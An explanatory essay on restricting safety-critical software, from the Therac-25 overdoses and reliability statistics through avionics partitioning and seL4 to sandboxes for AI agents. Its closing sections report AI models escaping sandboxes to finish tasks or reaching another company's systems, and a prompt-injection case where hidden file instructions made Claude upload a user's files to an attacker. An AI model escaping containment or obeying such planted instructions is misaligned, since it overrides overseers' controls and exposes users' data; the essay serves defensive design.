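# Limiting What Safety-Critical Software May Do, and Showing That the Limits Hold

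## Safety-critical software and why its actions are limited

Software is safety-critical if its failure can cause death, injury, major damage or the loss of an essential service. Such software steers aircraft, shuts down reactors and sets radiation doses. Its developers try to get it right, but they usually also restrict what it can do, so that any error they miss does less damage. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, is a widely cited example of what can happen without such restrictions.

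### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with a beam of electrons. For shallow tissue, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tissue, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, which also had a third position with a mirror for lining up the patient using ordinary light, with the beam off. If the X-ray current came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, a highly concentrated beam could reach the patient. Makers of such machines had traditionally relied on electromechanical interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for much of this protection.

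Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25 machines. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Three of the patients died from the overdose or related complications.

The two accidents in Tyler, Texas, are the best understood, because the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the technician until they could reproduce the malfunction at will. She had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, moved the cursor back up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. The software took about as long to set the machine's bending magnets, and it checked for edits only at the start. One routine therefore left the beam set for X-rays while another, running at the same time, moved the turntable to match the corrected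 entry. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the beam and turntable settings matched. In the first Tyler accident, the radiation saturated the dose sensors, so they read low, and the console showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 requested. The technician pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless stoppages. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescription of 180.

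The overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different error. During set-up, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, the program checked the turntable's position before allowing the beam. The counter was a single byte, which can hold no value above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. The technician pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, with the turntable still in the mirror position. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. Leveson and Turner saw no way to establish which errors caused the first three accidents.

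The Tyler bug, which killed two people in Texas, also existed in an older machine, the Therac-20, which shared some of the same software. The physicist Frank Borger had noticed that each new class of students training on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. After the Tyler accidents, he traced the shutdowns to the students' erratic editing and to the same bug. In Chicago the bug only caused shutdowns, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on.

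### Terms

A fault is a defect or disturbance, a failure is the wrong behaviour that results, and a hazard is a state that can lead to harm. In Tyler, the fault was code that missed a quick edit, the failure was a beam setting that did not match the turntable, and the hazard was X-ray current with no filter in its path. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but its circuits prevented the hazard.

A trusted component is one that must work correctly for the safety argument to hold. An untrusted component is one that engineers assume, when making that argument, may do anything its interfaces permit. The terms describe a component's role rather than its quality, so even good code can be untrusted. Bad code can also be trusted, which is the situation to avoid. On the Therac-20, the protective circuits were trusted, and an engineer could treat the data-entry software as untrusted. On the Therac-25,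 nearly everything was trusted, including the code that handled the cursor keys.

A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which a program can reach only what someone has given it. Lane-limiting is the broader practice of confining an automated system to an assigned set of actions, amounts, rates and conditions. The term is not standard, and each industry has its own names for the practice. Radiation engineers speak of interlocks, avionics engineers of partitioning, developers of automated vehicles of an operational design domain, and computer security specialists of access control. In all these fields, the operator is whoever runs the system and is responsible for its use (in Tyler, the hospital), and the vendor is whoever builds or sells it.

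### The argument for limiting

In 1987 Ed Miller, who directed standards enforcement for radiological devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote about the agency's review of the repairs to the Therac-25. He said the FDA could not be certain that anyone had found every software problem capable of causing a wrong dose, but he was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Those features included a circuit, independent of the software, that cut the beam after a single pulse above a fixed threshold, so his confidence no longer depended on the whole program being correct.

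In general form the reasoning has three premises:

1. Nobody can show by testing alone that complex software is safe enough for the most dangerous jobs.
2. Engineers can check a small component that enforces limits much more thoroughly than they can check the whole system.
3. If that component works, errors elsewhere cannot cause the worst harm.

Each of these has a weak point, and the weak points matter in practice, because they are where limited systems still go wrong.

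### What failure-free testing can prove

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The company's quality assurance manager later said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant hours of use.

If software fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of no failure in n hours is e^(−λn). A high λ makes n hours without a failure unlikely, so the usual convention is to rule out any λ that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate of 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Even if AECL's 2,700 hours had been free of failures, they would have supported a claim no stronger than one failure in 900 hours.

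The bound shrinks only as fast as the testing grows, which is tolerable for modest targets and hopeless for extreme ones:

| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running | 100 units running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |
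| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is a real target for airliners. The figure quoted most often is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although the requirement as written excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that this target is less strict than it looks. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, one critical system among many would still have about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure.

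In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached similar figures by a different method. They took a requirement ten times stricter, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated how long a test would run before its first failure. The test would run for about 1.14 million years with one unit and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that test budgets for fault-tolerant computers rarely cover more than ten units.

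Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence, do not help much. Littlewood and Strigini showed that an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. An observer who concludes after those 1,000 hours that the median time to failure is a million hours must essentially have believed it beforehand.

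Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend to a flight-control target, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly, the count of failure-free time must restart after each one.

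The premise is weaker outside this extreme region. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.32 years of testing to meet the billion-to-one standard, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. They thought even that was optimistic, and a flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but conceded that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

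Software may be safe even if nobody can show that it is. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches, full of complex software, that were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned this from years of service on very many copies. Before such a record exists, a buyer has no comparable grounds for confidence. That seems reason enough not to rely on software alone in a machine that can kill someone the first time it fails.

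### A part small enough to check

Computer security researchers worked out much of the theory of using small components to enforce limits in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported an expert panel's recommendations. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the monitor be tamperproof, that the system invoke it for every attempt, and that it be small enough for people to be sure their analysis and tests of it were complete. GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, met none of these requirements. It ran most of its own code with the memory checks suspended, it contained 200,000 to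 300,000 instructions including its supporting software, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. They wrote that this mainly limits the damage from "an accident or error", neither of which requires an attacker. Another is complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then.

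The Therac-25's two known bugs closely fit Saltzer and Schroeder's warnings, although they had a different kind of system in mind. In Yakima, the program skipped one check in 256. In Tyler, it kept using a beam setting derived from an entry that the technician had since changed.

They wanted the protection mechanism to be small because somebody has to find its errors by reading the code line by line, which works only when there is little to read. Normal use does not reveal these errors, because normal users seldom try forbidden things. They also wanted the mechanism to refuse whatever nobody had explicitly permitted (an allow-list, in later terms). A mistake in an allow-list tends to block something legitimate, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed.

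The later safety analysis of the Therac-25 gives this some support. An outside consultant inspected the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no improper path in the code for scanning the beam and selecting its energy, but the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection could not give high confidence in this finding. AECL responded by adding interlocks for those two functions that worked independently of the computer.

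Even a small enforcing part can contain errors. The turntable check in Yakima was a simple limit, and it was flawed. Testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability in an enforcing part any more than in other software, so confidence at that level has to come from analysis or mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they judged that it could not yet do so for any problem. They worried more that a proof relies on a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. A checker also depends on accurate measurements. The sensors in Tyler were saturated, so even flawless code reading them would have indicated an underdose.

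One reply is that the limit has to work only when the main software fails, so two modest reliabilities might combine into a very high one. But the two failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. A plain hardware cut-off probably has less in common with the program it guards than a second program would, which is a good reason to prefer one, though this rests on judgement rather than measurement.

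### Harms that a limit does not stop

Even if the enforcing part works perfectly, it prevents only the harms that somebody foresaw and expressed as forbidden actions. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it involved coding errors. Most computer-related accidents up to then had involved none, and had happened because the requirements omitted something or handled a condition wrongly. If designers derive the limits from the same incomplete requirements as the software, the limits will have the same gap as the software.

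Limits also cannot prevent some harms, such as those caused by software doing too little. In *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby distinguishes properties that require that nothing bad happens from those that require that something good eventually happens, and holds that designers can enforce only the first kind. A cut-off can keep a beam from burning a patient but cannot make the beam treat the tumour. Users of the Therac-25 complained of underdoses of 10 to 30 per cent, which a cap on pulse size does not correct. The problem is worse in aircraft, where switching off is rarely safe, so some designs pair a runtime monitor with a simpler controller that can take over.

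Rushby also observes that no single component makes an airplane safe, though one can easily make it unsafe. A limit therefore supports a narrow claim, such as "this machine will stop after one pulse above this threshold". A narrow claim can still be useful. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) concludes that a useful claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A vendor who wants to claim more must assemble many such claims, with their evidence, into a structured argument known as a safety case.

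### Accidents and attackers

Safety here concerns accidents, while security concerns people who intend to do harm or gain unauthorized access. Security engineers generally have to assume a stronger opponent than safety engineers do, which Rushby describes as active malice rather than Mother Nature.

The difference undermines statistical evidence in particular. The 3/n bound holds only if the inputs in testing resemble the inputs in service, and an attacker chooses inputs because they are unusual. A technician hits the gap in the Yakima check by bad luck, but somebody who knows about the gap can keep trying to hit it. Anderson found that the controls in commercial computers of 1972 were designed to contain accidents and errors, because their designers had never expected deliberate attacks. Every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded. He added that a failed attempt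 would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Butler and Finelli later reached much the same conclusion about testing for reliability.

One limit can often protect against both accidents and deliberate harm because it restricts an action whatever its cause. A circuit that cuts the beam after one excessive pulse works whether a typing slip, a counter rolling over or a saboteur caused the pulse. Least privilege works the same way. A program that cannot access the payroll file cannot damage it, either by mistake or on someone's instructions.

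The overlap between safety and security ends where an attacker can tamper with the limit itself. After the second Tyler accident, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and fix its contacts open with insulating tape. Tape may protect against an absent-minded technician, but anyone can peel it off. Anderson included resistance to tampering in his requirements for this reason. Secrecy is another exception because, as Rushby notes, any observable variation in a system's behaviour can disclose information. A program may therefore leak a secret without taking any action that a safety engineer would have thought to forbid.

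### Four questions

Whatever an industry calls its limits, they answer four questions, and the repairs to the Therac-25 touch on all of them.

On the original machine, the software could turn on the beam without an independent device checking the turntable's position. The final repair plan added interlocks between the software and the beam.

After the repairs, the machine could not fire with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions, and it could deliver X-ray treatment only with the target and the filter in place.

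The original design shut off the high voltage only after three consecutive high readings from the dose sensors, which took 300 milliseconds. The new design shut it off after a single high pulse.

AECL's machine at first responded poorly when it hit a limit. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The technician pressed the key to proceed, and did so after each further stop, until the fifth pause locked the machine. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to make such malfunctions suspend treatment. AECL instead reduced the permitted retries from five to three. In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, the company proposed that malfunctions should suspend treatment. It later wanted to keep the simple pause for some dose-rate and beam-tilt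 malfunctions, but dropped this idea that December after the FDA objected. Under the final plan, in July 1987, every interruption from the dose-measuring system suspended treatment, and the technician had to re-enter all the settings before restarting.

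## Isolation: keeping a program away from memory, time and devices it does not own

Isolation prevents a program from affecting another program or a device except through channels the designers intended. It matters wherever programs share a computer, as the beam, turntable and keyboard routines did on the Therac-25.

### Strict and safe protection

Rushby's *Partitioning and Protection* takes its definitions of strict and safe protection from CAST-2, a position paper by a group of aircraft certification authorities. Component X is strictly protected from component Y if nothing Y does affects X's operation, and safely protected if nothing Y does affects X's safety properties.

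Suppose a brake controller must respond within 10 milliseconds and normally takes 4, and a music player runs on the same chip. If the player sometimes delays the response to 6 milliseconds, the controller does not have strict protection. It still has safe protection, as long as the player can never push the response past 10. Strict protection is easier to test because any effect counts as a violation, while safe protection depends on somebody having listed the safety properties correctly. Either kind can apply in one direction only, since the music player may need no protection from the controller.

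Isolation limits what a program can reach or affect, while permissions limit what it may do with the things it can reach. A program isolated in a virtual machine cannot reach the files on the host computer. If the operator shares one folder with the program, permissions determine whether it may read, change or delete the files in that folder. A program can stay within its permissions and still break isolation, for example by using the memory it shares with another program so heavily that the other program misses a deadline.

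### From separate computers to partitions

Airliners traditionally had a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle and flight management. The systems shared almost nothing, so a fault in one was unlikely to spread. But the arrangement was expensive. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, counted as many as 50 processors among the major functions of a large modern airliner. Separate systems were also hard to coordinate, since the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, and each kept disturbing the other. Manufacturers therefore began to run several functions on one shared computer, an approach called integrated modular avionics.

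When programs share a computer, a fault in one can spread to another. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. If faults can spread this way, developers have to check every program on the computer as thoroughly as the most critical one. Partitioning stops faults from spreading by giving each program an enclosed share of the computer, called a partition, so developers can check each program only as thoroughly as its own function requires.

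Rushby proposed as a benchmark that a shared computer should keep faults from spreading as effectively as an ideal system in which every partition has its own processor, devices and dedicated communication lines. Engineers at the avionics company Collins preferred a different requirement, that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. This is close to strict protection, and it lets developers test a program with the other partitions empty and expect it to run identically when those partitions are full. The requirement needs some qualification because most programs on an aircraft exchange data on purpose.

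When a processor fails, every partition on it stops, so designers run copies of the important functions on other processors.

### How partitioning works

**Memory.** A small piece of trusted software, the kernel, gives each partition its own region of memory. Whenever a program reads or writes an address, the hardware's memory management unit (MMU) checks the address against a table for the current partition. Only the kernel can change the table, because doing so requires a privileged processor mode that ordinary programs cannot enter. To switch partitions, the kernel saves the processor's registers, loads those of the next partition and installs its table. Engineers can also enforce memory limits by validating a program's code before it runs, but the MMU checks each access as it happens. Rushby pointed out that radiation could flip one bit in the MMU's table and systematically send one partition's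 accesses into another's memory, so he favoured simple units with hard-wired values where designers had the choice.

**Time.** Before handing the processor to a partition, the kernel sets a timer. If the program is still running when the timer fires, the kernel takes the processor back. This may not be enough if the program has locked a device that others need, or has left it in an inconsistent state. Rushby concluded that partitions should not share such devices directly, and that a separate management partition should own each one and handle requests for it. Interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor, also take time from whichever partition is running. Designers can delay them until the partition they are meant for runs, or have programs check their devices at regular intervals instead.

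Many systems add a watchdog timer, which resets the processor unless the software keeps restarting the countdown. On the Magellan spacecraft, a runaway program became stuck in a loop that did nothing except restart the countdown.

**Devices.** On most processors, programs control devices by writing to particular memory addresses, so the MMU can protect devices too. If several partitions send commands to the same device, a manager must check those commands. Rushby describes a software fault on the Clementine spacecraft, which had no such check. The fault sent garbage over a shared bus, and an attached device interpreted it as an order to fire all the thrusters without limit. Some devices move data in and out of memory without involving the processor (direct memory access, or DMA) and may bypass the MMU. Designers can restrict these devices by hard-wiring some of their address lines or by adding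 a second checking unit, called an IOMMU.

Partitions exchange data through buffers that one partition can write and another can read. Each pair needs its own buffer, or one sender could overwrite another's message. The receiver must allow for arbitrary data arriving at any moment. Under a fixed schedule, the sender must not wait for a reply, because a faulty receiver might never send one.

Between computers, the main danger is a processor that transmits constantly and blocks the shared line. Engineers call such a processor a babbling idiot. One remedy is a bus guardian, a separate device that has its own copy of the schedule and blocks transmissions outside the processor's assigned times.

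### A runaway program in an ARINC 653 schedule

ARINC 653 is an avionics standard for the interface between partitioned operating systems and the applications that run on them. The operating system repeats a fixed cycle, the major frame, in which each partition has one or more windows of time. Here is an invented schedule with a 50-millisecond major frame:

| Window | Partition | Normal frame | Frame with a runaway logger |
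|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | Flight control | Finishes at 14 ms | Finishes at 14 ms |
| 20–35 ms | Navigation | Finishes at 31 ms | Finishes at 31 ms |
| 35–50 ms | Maintenance logger | Finishes at 44 ms | Enters an endless loop at 38 ms |

At 50 milliseconds the timer fires. The operating system saves the logger's state and starts flight control on time. At 85 milliseconds the logger gets its next window, keeps looping, and loses the processor again at 100. From then on it wastes 30 per cent of the processor's time, which is its full share. The operating system can also restart the logger at the beginning of a window. Without the timer, flight control would not have run again after the logger began to loop.

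The drawback of this schedule is that it is rigid. If the pilot presses a button at 21 milliseconds and flight control has to respond, it cannot do so until 50 milliseconds. A new task that has to run every 10 milliseconds does not fit the schedule.

The protection has a gap, because a DMA transfer can continue after the program that started it loses the processor. If the logger starts a 4-millisecond transfer at 49 milliseconds and loses the processor at 50, the transfer continues until 53 and competes with flight control for memory. Rapita Systems, which sells timing-analysis tools, gives this as an example of how one partition can slow another even on a single-core processor. The operating system therefore has to stop a partition's devices as well as its program. It must also put a firm limit on how much the start of each window can vary.

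### Why compliance is not enough

A product can offer every function that ARINC 653 requires and still fail to isolate its partitions. The standard defines an interface and assumes that the underlying system provides partitioning. According to its scope statement, quoted by Rapita Systems, compliance does not assure robust partitioning, and the standard gives no guidance on how to achieve it. DO-297, which covers the certification of integrated modular avionics, requires that a hosted application have no unintended effect on the others. A buyer who sees "ARINC 653 compliant" on a data sheet should therefore ask for separate evidence of isolation.

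Carmakers instead use the term freedom from interference, which ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines as the absence of cascading failures between components that could violate a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another to fail. The music player that delays the brakes from 4 to 6 milliseconds would satisfy this definition, so the standard requires something like safe protection. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) lists the faults that engineers should consider under the standard. Timing faults include blocked execution, deadlock and incorrect allocation of processor time, and memory faults include corrupted content and access to memory that belongs to another component.

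These safety rules may leave secrets exposed. As Cesarano and colleagues note, the aviation software standard DO-178C forbids one partition from contaminating another's code or data, but does not forbid reading it. For safety, the schedule must also prevent a partition from reducing the processor time available to its neighbour, and for security it should keep the partition from detecting whether the neighbour is using the processor at all.

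Most current multiprocessor chips contain access protection units, which can keep one processor away from another's memory and devices, but only if they are configured correctly. Dörr (2024), in *Pattern-Based Logical Isolation for Safety-Critical Multicore Systems*, found them difficult to configure in practice, especially where several chips are connected. He built a tool that generates the settings from a model of the system and lists the cascading failures that remain possible despite them.

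### Shared caches and memory buses

The schedule above relies on only one partition running at a time, but the cores of a multicore processor run different programs simultaneously. According to Rapita Systems, ARINC 653, DO-178C and DO-297 were written with single-core processors in mind.

Suppose flight control runs on one core and a video program on another, each with its own region of memory. The cores share a cache, which is a small, fast store of recently used data, and the main memory they fetch from when the cache lacks what they need. If both request data at once, the hardware serves one and makes the other wait. The video program can also push flight control's data out of the cache, so that flight control has to fetch it again from slower main memory. These delays can make flight control finish late even though the video program never reads or writes flight control's data and the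 memory management unit (MMU) allows all its requests.

Dividing the cache between the programs prevents the second problem but not the first. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes an earlier experiment on two ARM processor designs whose caches are split into banks, each with its own queue of requests. A program with its own core and its own portion of the cache ran up to ten times slower when a program on another core flooded the same bank with requests. The slowdown disappeared when the two programs used different banks.

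Main memory has banks too, and a bank needs time to move from one row of data to another. The worst case occurs when every request goes to a different row of the same bank. Each request delivers 64 bytes, so if changing rows takes 60 nanoseconds, the bank can supply at most 64/60 bytes per nanosecond, or about 1.07 gigabytes per second. Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, call this the guaranteed bandwidth and measured it on four machines:

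| Machine | Memory banks | Peak (GB/s) | Guaranteed, calculated (GB/s) | Guaranteed, measured (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 8 | 12.8 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 16 | 17.1 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| Intel i7-8700 desktop | 128 | 34.1 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin AGX | 256 | 204.8 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

The Jetson's peak bandwidth is 16 times the Raspberry Pi 4's, but its guaranteed bandwidth is almost the same. Manufacturers have raised peak bandwidth mainly by adding memory banks that work in parallel, which does not help when all requests go to one bank.

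This undermines the common remedy of limiting each core's total memory traffic. If engineers set the limit by the peak, a program can cause severe delays with little traffic by concentrating it on one bank. If they set it by the guaranteed figure, they waste most of the memory's bandwidth. Sullivan and colleagues designed a hardware regulator that limits the traffic to each bank separately. In a detailed simulation of an open-source chip, less critical programs averaged 5.74 times the throughput they had under a regulator that ignored banks, and time-critical programs were equally well protected.

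Even an isolation mechanism can cause delays. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, studied the IOMMU, which checks memory accesses by devices. It keeps recent address translations in a small cache, which held 64 entries for each cluster of devices on the board they tested. When another device filled the cache, small transfers took up to 1.79 times as long. Large transfers slowed down less because translation made up a smaller part of their total time.

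*Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) reports a more dramatic result. One task ran every 100 milliseconds, and a second ran every 200 and wrote heavily to memory. The first missed about half its deadlines because the two overlapped every other time it ran. Software that detected the contention and paused the second task brought the first back close to its normal timing. But both tasks ran on the same core, so competition for the core itself may explain some of the delay, which makes the result weaker evidence about interference between cores.

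Most of these figures come from programs that researchers wrote to cause as much interference as possible, and ordinary software would probably cause much less. Engineers cannot rely on that if their safety argument assumes the neighbouring program is untrusted, so they have to reserve enough time for the worst case. With a tenfold slowdown, a task that takes 2 milliseconds alone needs 20, which is flight control's entire window in the earlier schedule.

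### What AC 20-193 asks for

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses the problem in advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The circular applies to processors with two or more active cores that host software at assurance levels A, B or C. Level A is for software whose malfunction could contribute to a catastrophic failure. The FAA will accept the approach in the circular as one way to satisfy the regulations, but the circular is not law. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) is the European counterpart.

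At levels A and B, the manufacturer must find the interference channels, the features of the chip through which programs might disturb each other, and verify that its countermeasures work. It must also allocate the chip's resources among the programs and check that their combined demand doesn't exceed the supply in the worst case. Every program must have enough time to finish while everything else is running. The FAA prefers tests on the real chip to simulations because the chip's internal mechanisms are proprietary and a simulation may represent them badly.

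A manufacturer that demonstrates robust partitioning may test each program and measure its worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, it must test programs together on the final hardware unless it shows that it has prevented or mitigated the interference between them. At level C, a manufacturer may skip the search for interference channels if its safety analysis does not call for robust partitioning, but it then loses the right to test programs separately.

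The FAA's definition of robust time partitioning is less strict than the Collins benchmark. It requires only that no partition exceed its allotted execution time, whether the other cores are idle or busy. A program may therefore run more slowly when other cores are busy, as long as it stays within its allotment. The FAA's circular does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation, or cores that run several threads at once. For cores that run several threads, the FAA says that neither industry nor regulators yet know enough to provide guidance.

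### Separation kernels and the seL4 proofs

Isolation relies on the kernel. If partitioning sits on top of a full operating system, the whole operating system becomes a trusted component. Rushby preferred a minimal kernel that only separates partitions, with operating-system services running inside each partition, where their faults affect only that partition. Cesarano and colleagues describe the modern form, the separation kernel or partitioning hypervisor. It allocates memory and processor time in advance, offers as few services as possible, and allows communication only through channels the designers have explicitly defined. The FAA expects partitioning software to meet at least the assurance level of the most critical program it separates.

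The best-known attempt to prove such a kernel correct is the work on seL4, a general-purpose microkernel that engineers can configure as a separation kernel. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research centre, completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as its formal specification requires. The proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and other classes of error inside the kernel. Later proofs showed that, in a suitably configured system, a program cannot alter or learn another program's data without authority. For some processors, researchers also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

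The proofs depend on assumptions. The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware works as described and that the start-up code, hand-written assembly code and cache handling are correct. It covered a single processor core. A DMA device that can write anywhere in memory invalidates the guarantees unless trusted software or an IOMMU restricts it. Configuration matters just as much. If an integrator gives two partitions write access to the same page of memory, a correct kernel will let both write to it.

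The proofs of confidentiality also leave out timing. They show that one partition cannot read another's data through memory that the kernel controls, but they do not show that a partition learns nothing from how long its own operations take. They also do not rule out the slowdowns measured on multicore chips. The proofs still provide much of the complete verification that Anderson wanted, but, as Littlewood and Strigini warned, they apply only as far as the assumptions about the surroundings hold.

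### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines for AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent that writes and runs code needs an enclosure for the same reason the maintenance logger does, but it must be allowed a far wider range of actions to be useful.

A container gives a program its own view of files and other programs, but the program normally shares the operating-system kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel may let it escape. Google's gVisor places a second kernel between the program and the shared one. This second kernel handles most of the program's requests itself and passes on only a restricted set. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, and a program that takes over that system still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine.

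Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company confines its AI model Claude in three products:

| Product | Enclosure | What Claude's code can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai code execution | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for one session | No access to the user's own files |
| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, no network by default | Users must judge requests for exceptions |
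| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders that the user shares | Slower start, and security software cannot see inside |

Claude Code, a tool for programmers, originally needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93 per cent of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic later added a sandbox, which cut the number of requests by 84 per cent. A process outside the sandbox still controls whether it is enforced for each command, so a misleading prompt or a careless approval can let a command run unconfined. Outsiders also reported three flaws that let a project folder make the tool run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed each one by making the tool ignore the folder's settings until the user had agreed.

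Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge technical commands, so the company made its boundary absolute. The virtual machine can access only the shared folders, and the user's credentials stay outside it. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up then made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the part that calls the model outside, while code still runs inside. It considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls the code's access to files and the network.

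Cowork also had a flaw that let an attacker steal files without escaping the virtual machine. The virtual machine worked as designed, but the network allow-list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload other files from the shared folder to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic then added a filter that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

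The company reports that, across the three products, gVisor, the hypervisors and other widely used components held, while the parts it built itself failed. This is a vendor's account of its own products, and it includes only the failures that somebody noticed. The pattern is still plausible, because many more people have attacked the standard components, and for much longer.

### When the sandbox fails

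Some security specialists object that sandboxes cannot hold capable AI agents, and some evidence supports them. Anthropic reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had left a sandbox and reached another company's systems (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sabin (2026), in *Forget the sandbox*, adds that agents can take unintended actions without escaping, through access they already have.

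Isolation can still limit damage, as it did in the Cowork flaw, where the virtual machine confined the loss to the shared folder. But these cases show that a safety argument should not rest on a single sandbox, particularly when the program inside may search for a way out. A year without an escape by ordinary software is little evidence that the sandbox will hold against such a program, just as it is little evidence that it will hold against a human attacker.

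Additional layers help to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two layers fails once in a thousand attempts. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together once in a million attempts. If the second layer also fails in one in ten of the cases where the first does, both fail together once in 10,000. Of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic lists for Cowork, four share a weakness because they depend on the operating system inside the virtual machine. An agent that gained full control of that system could defeat all four, leaving only the two that work from outside. The FAA reasons similarly when it suggests a "safety net" independent of the multicore chip, assuming that part of the system will misbehave.

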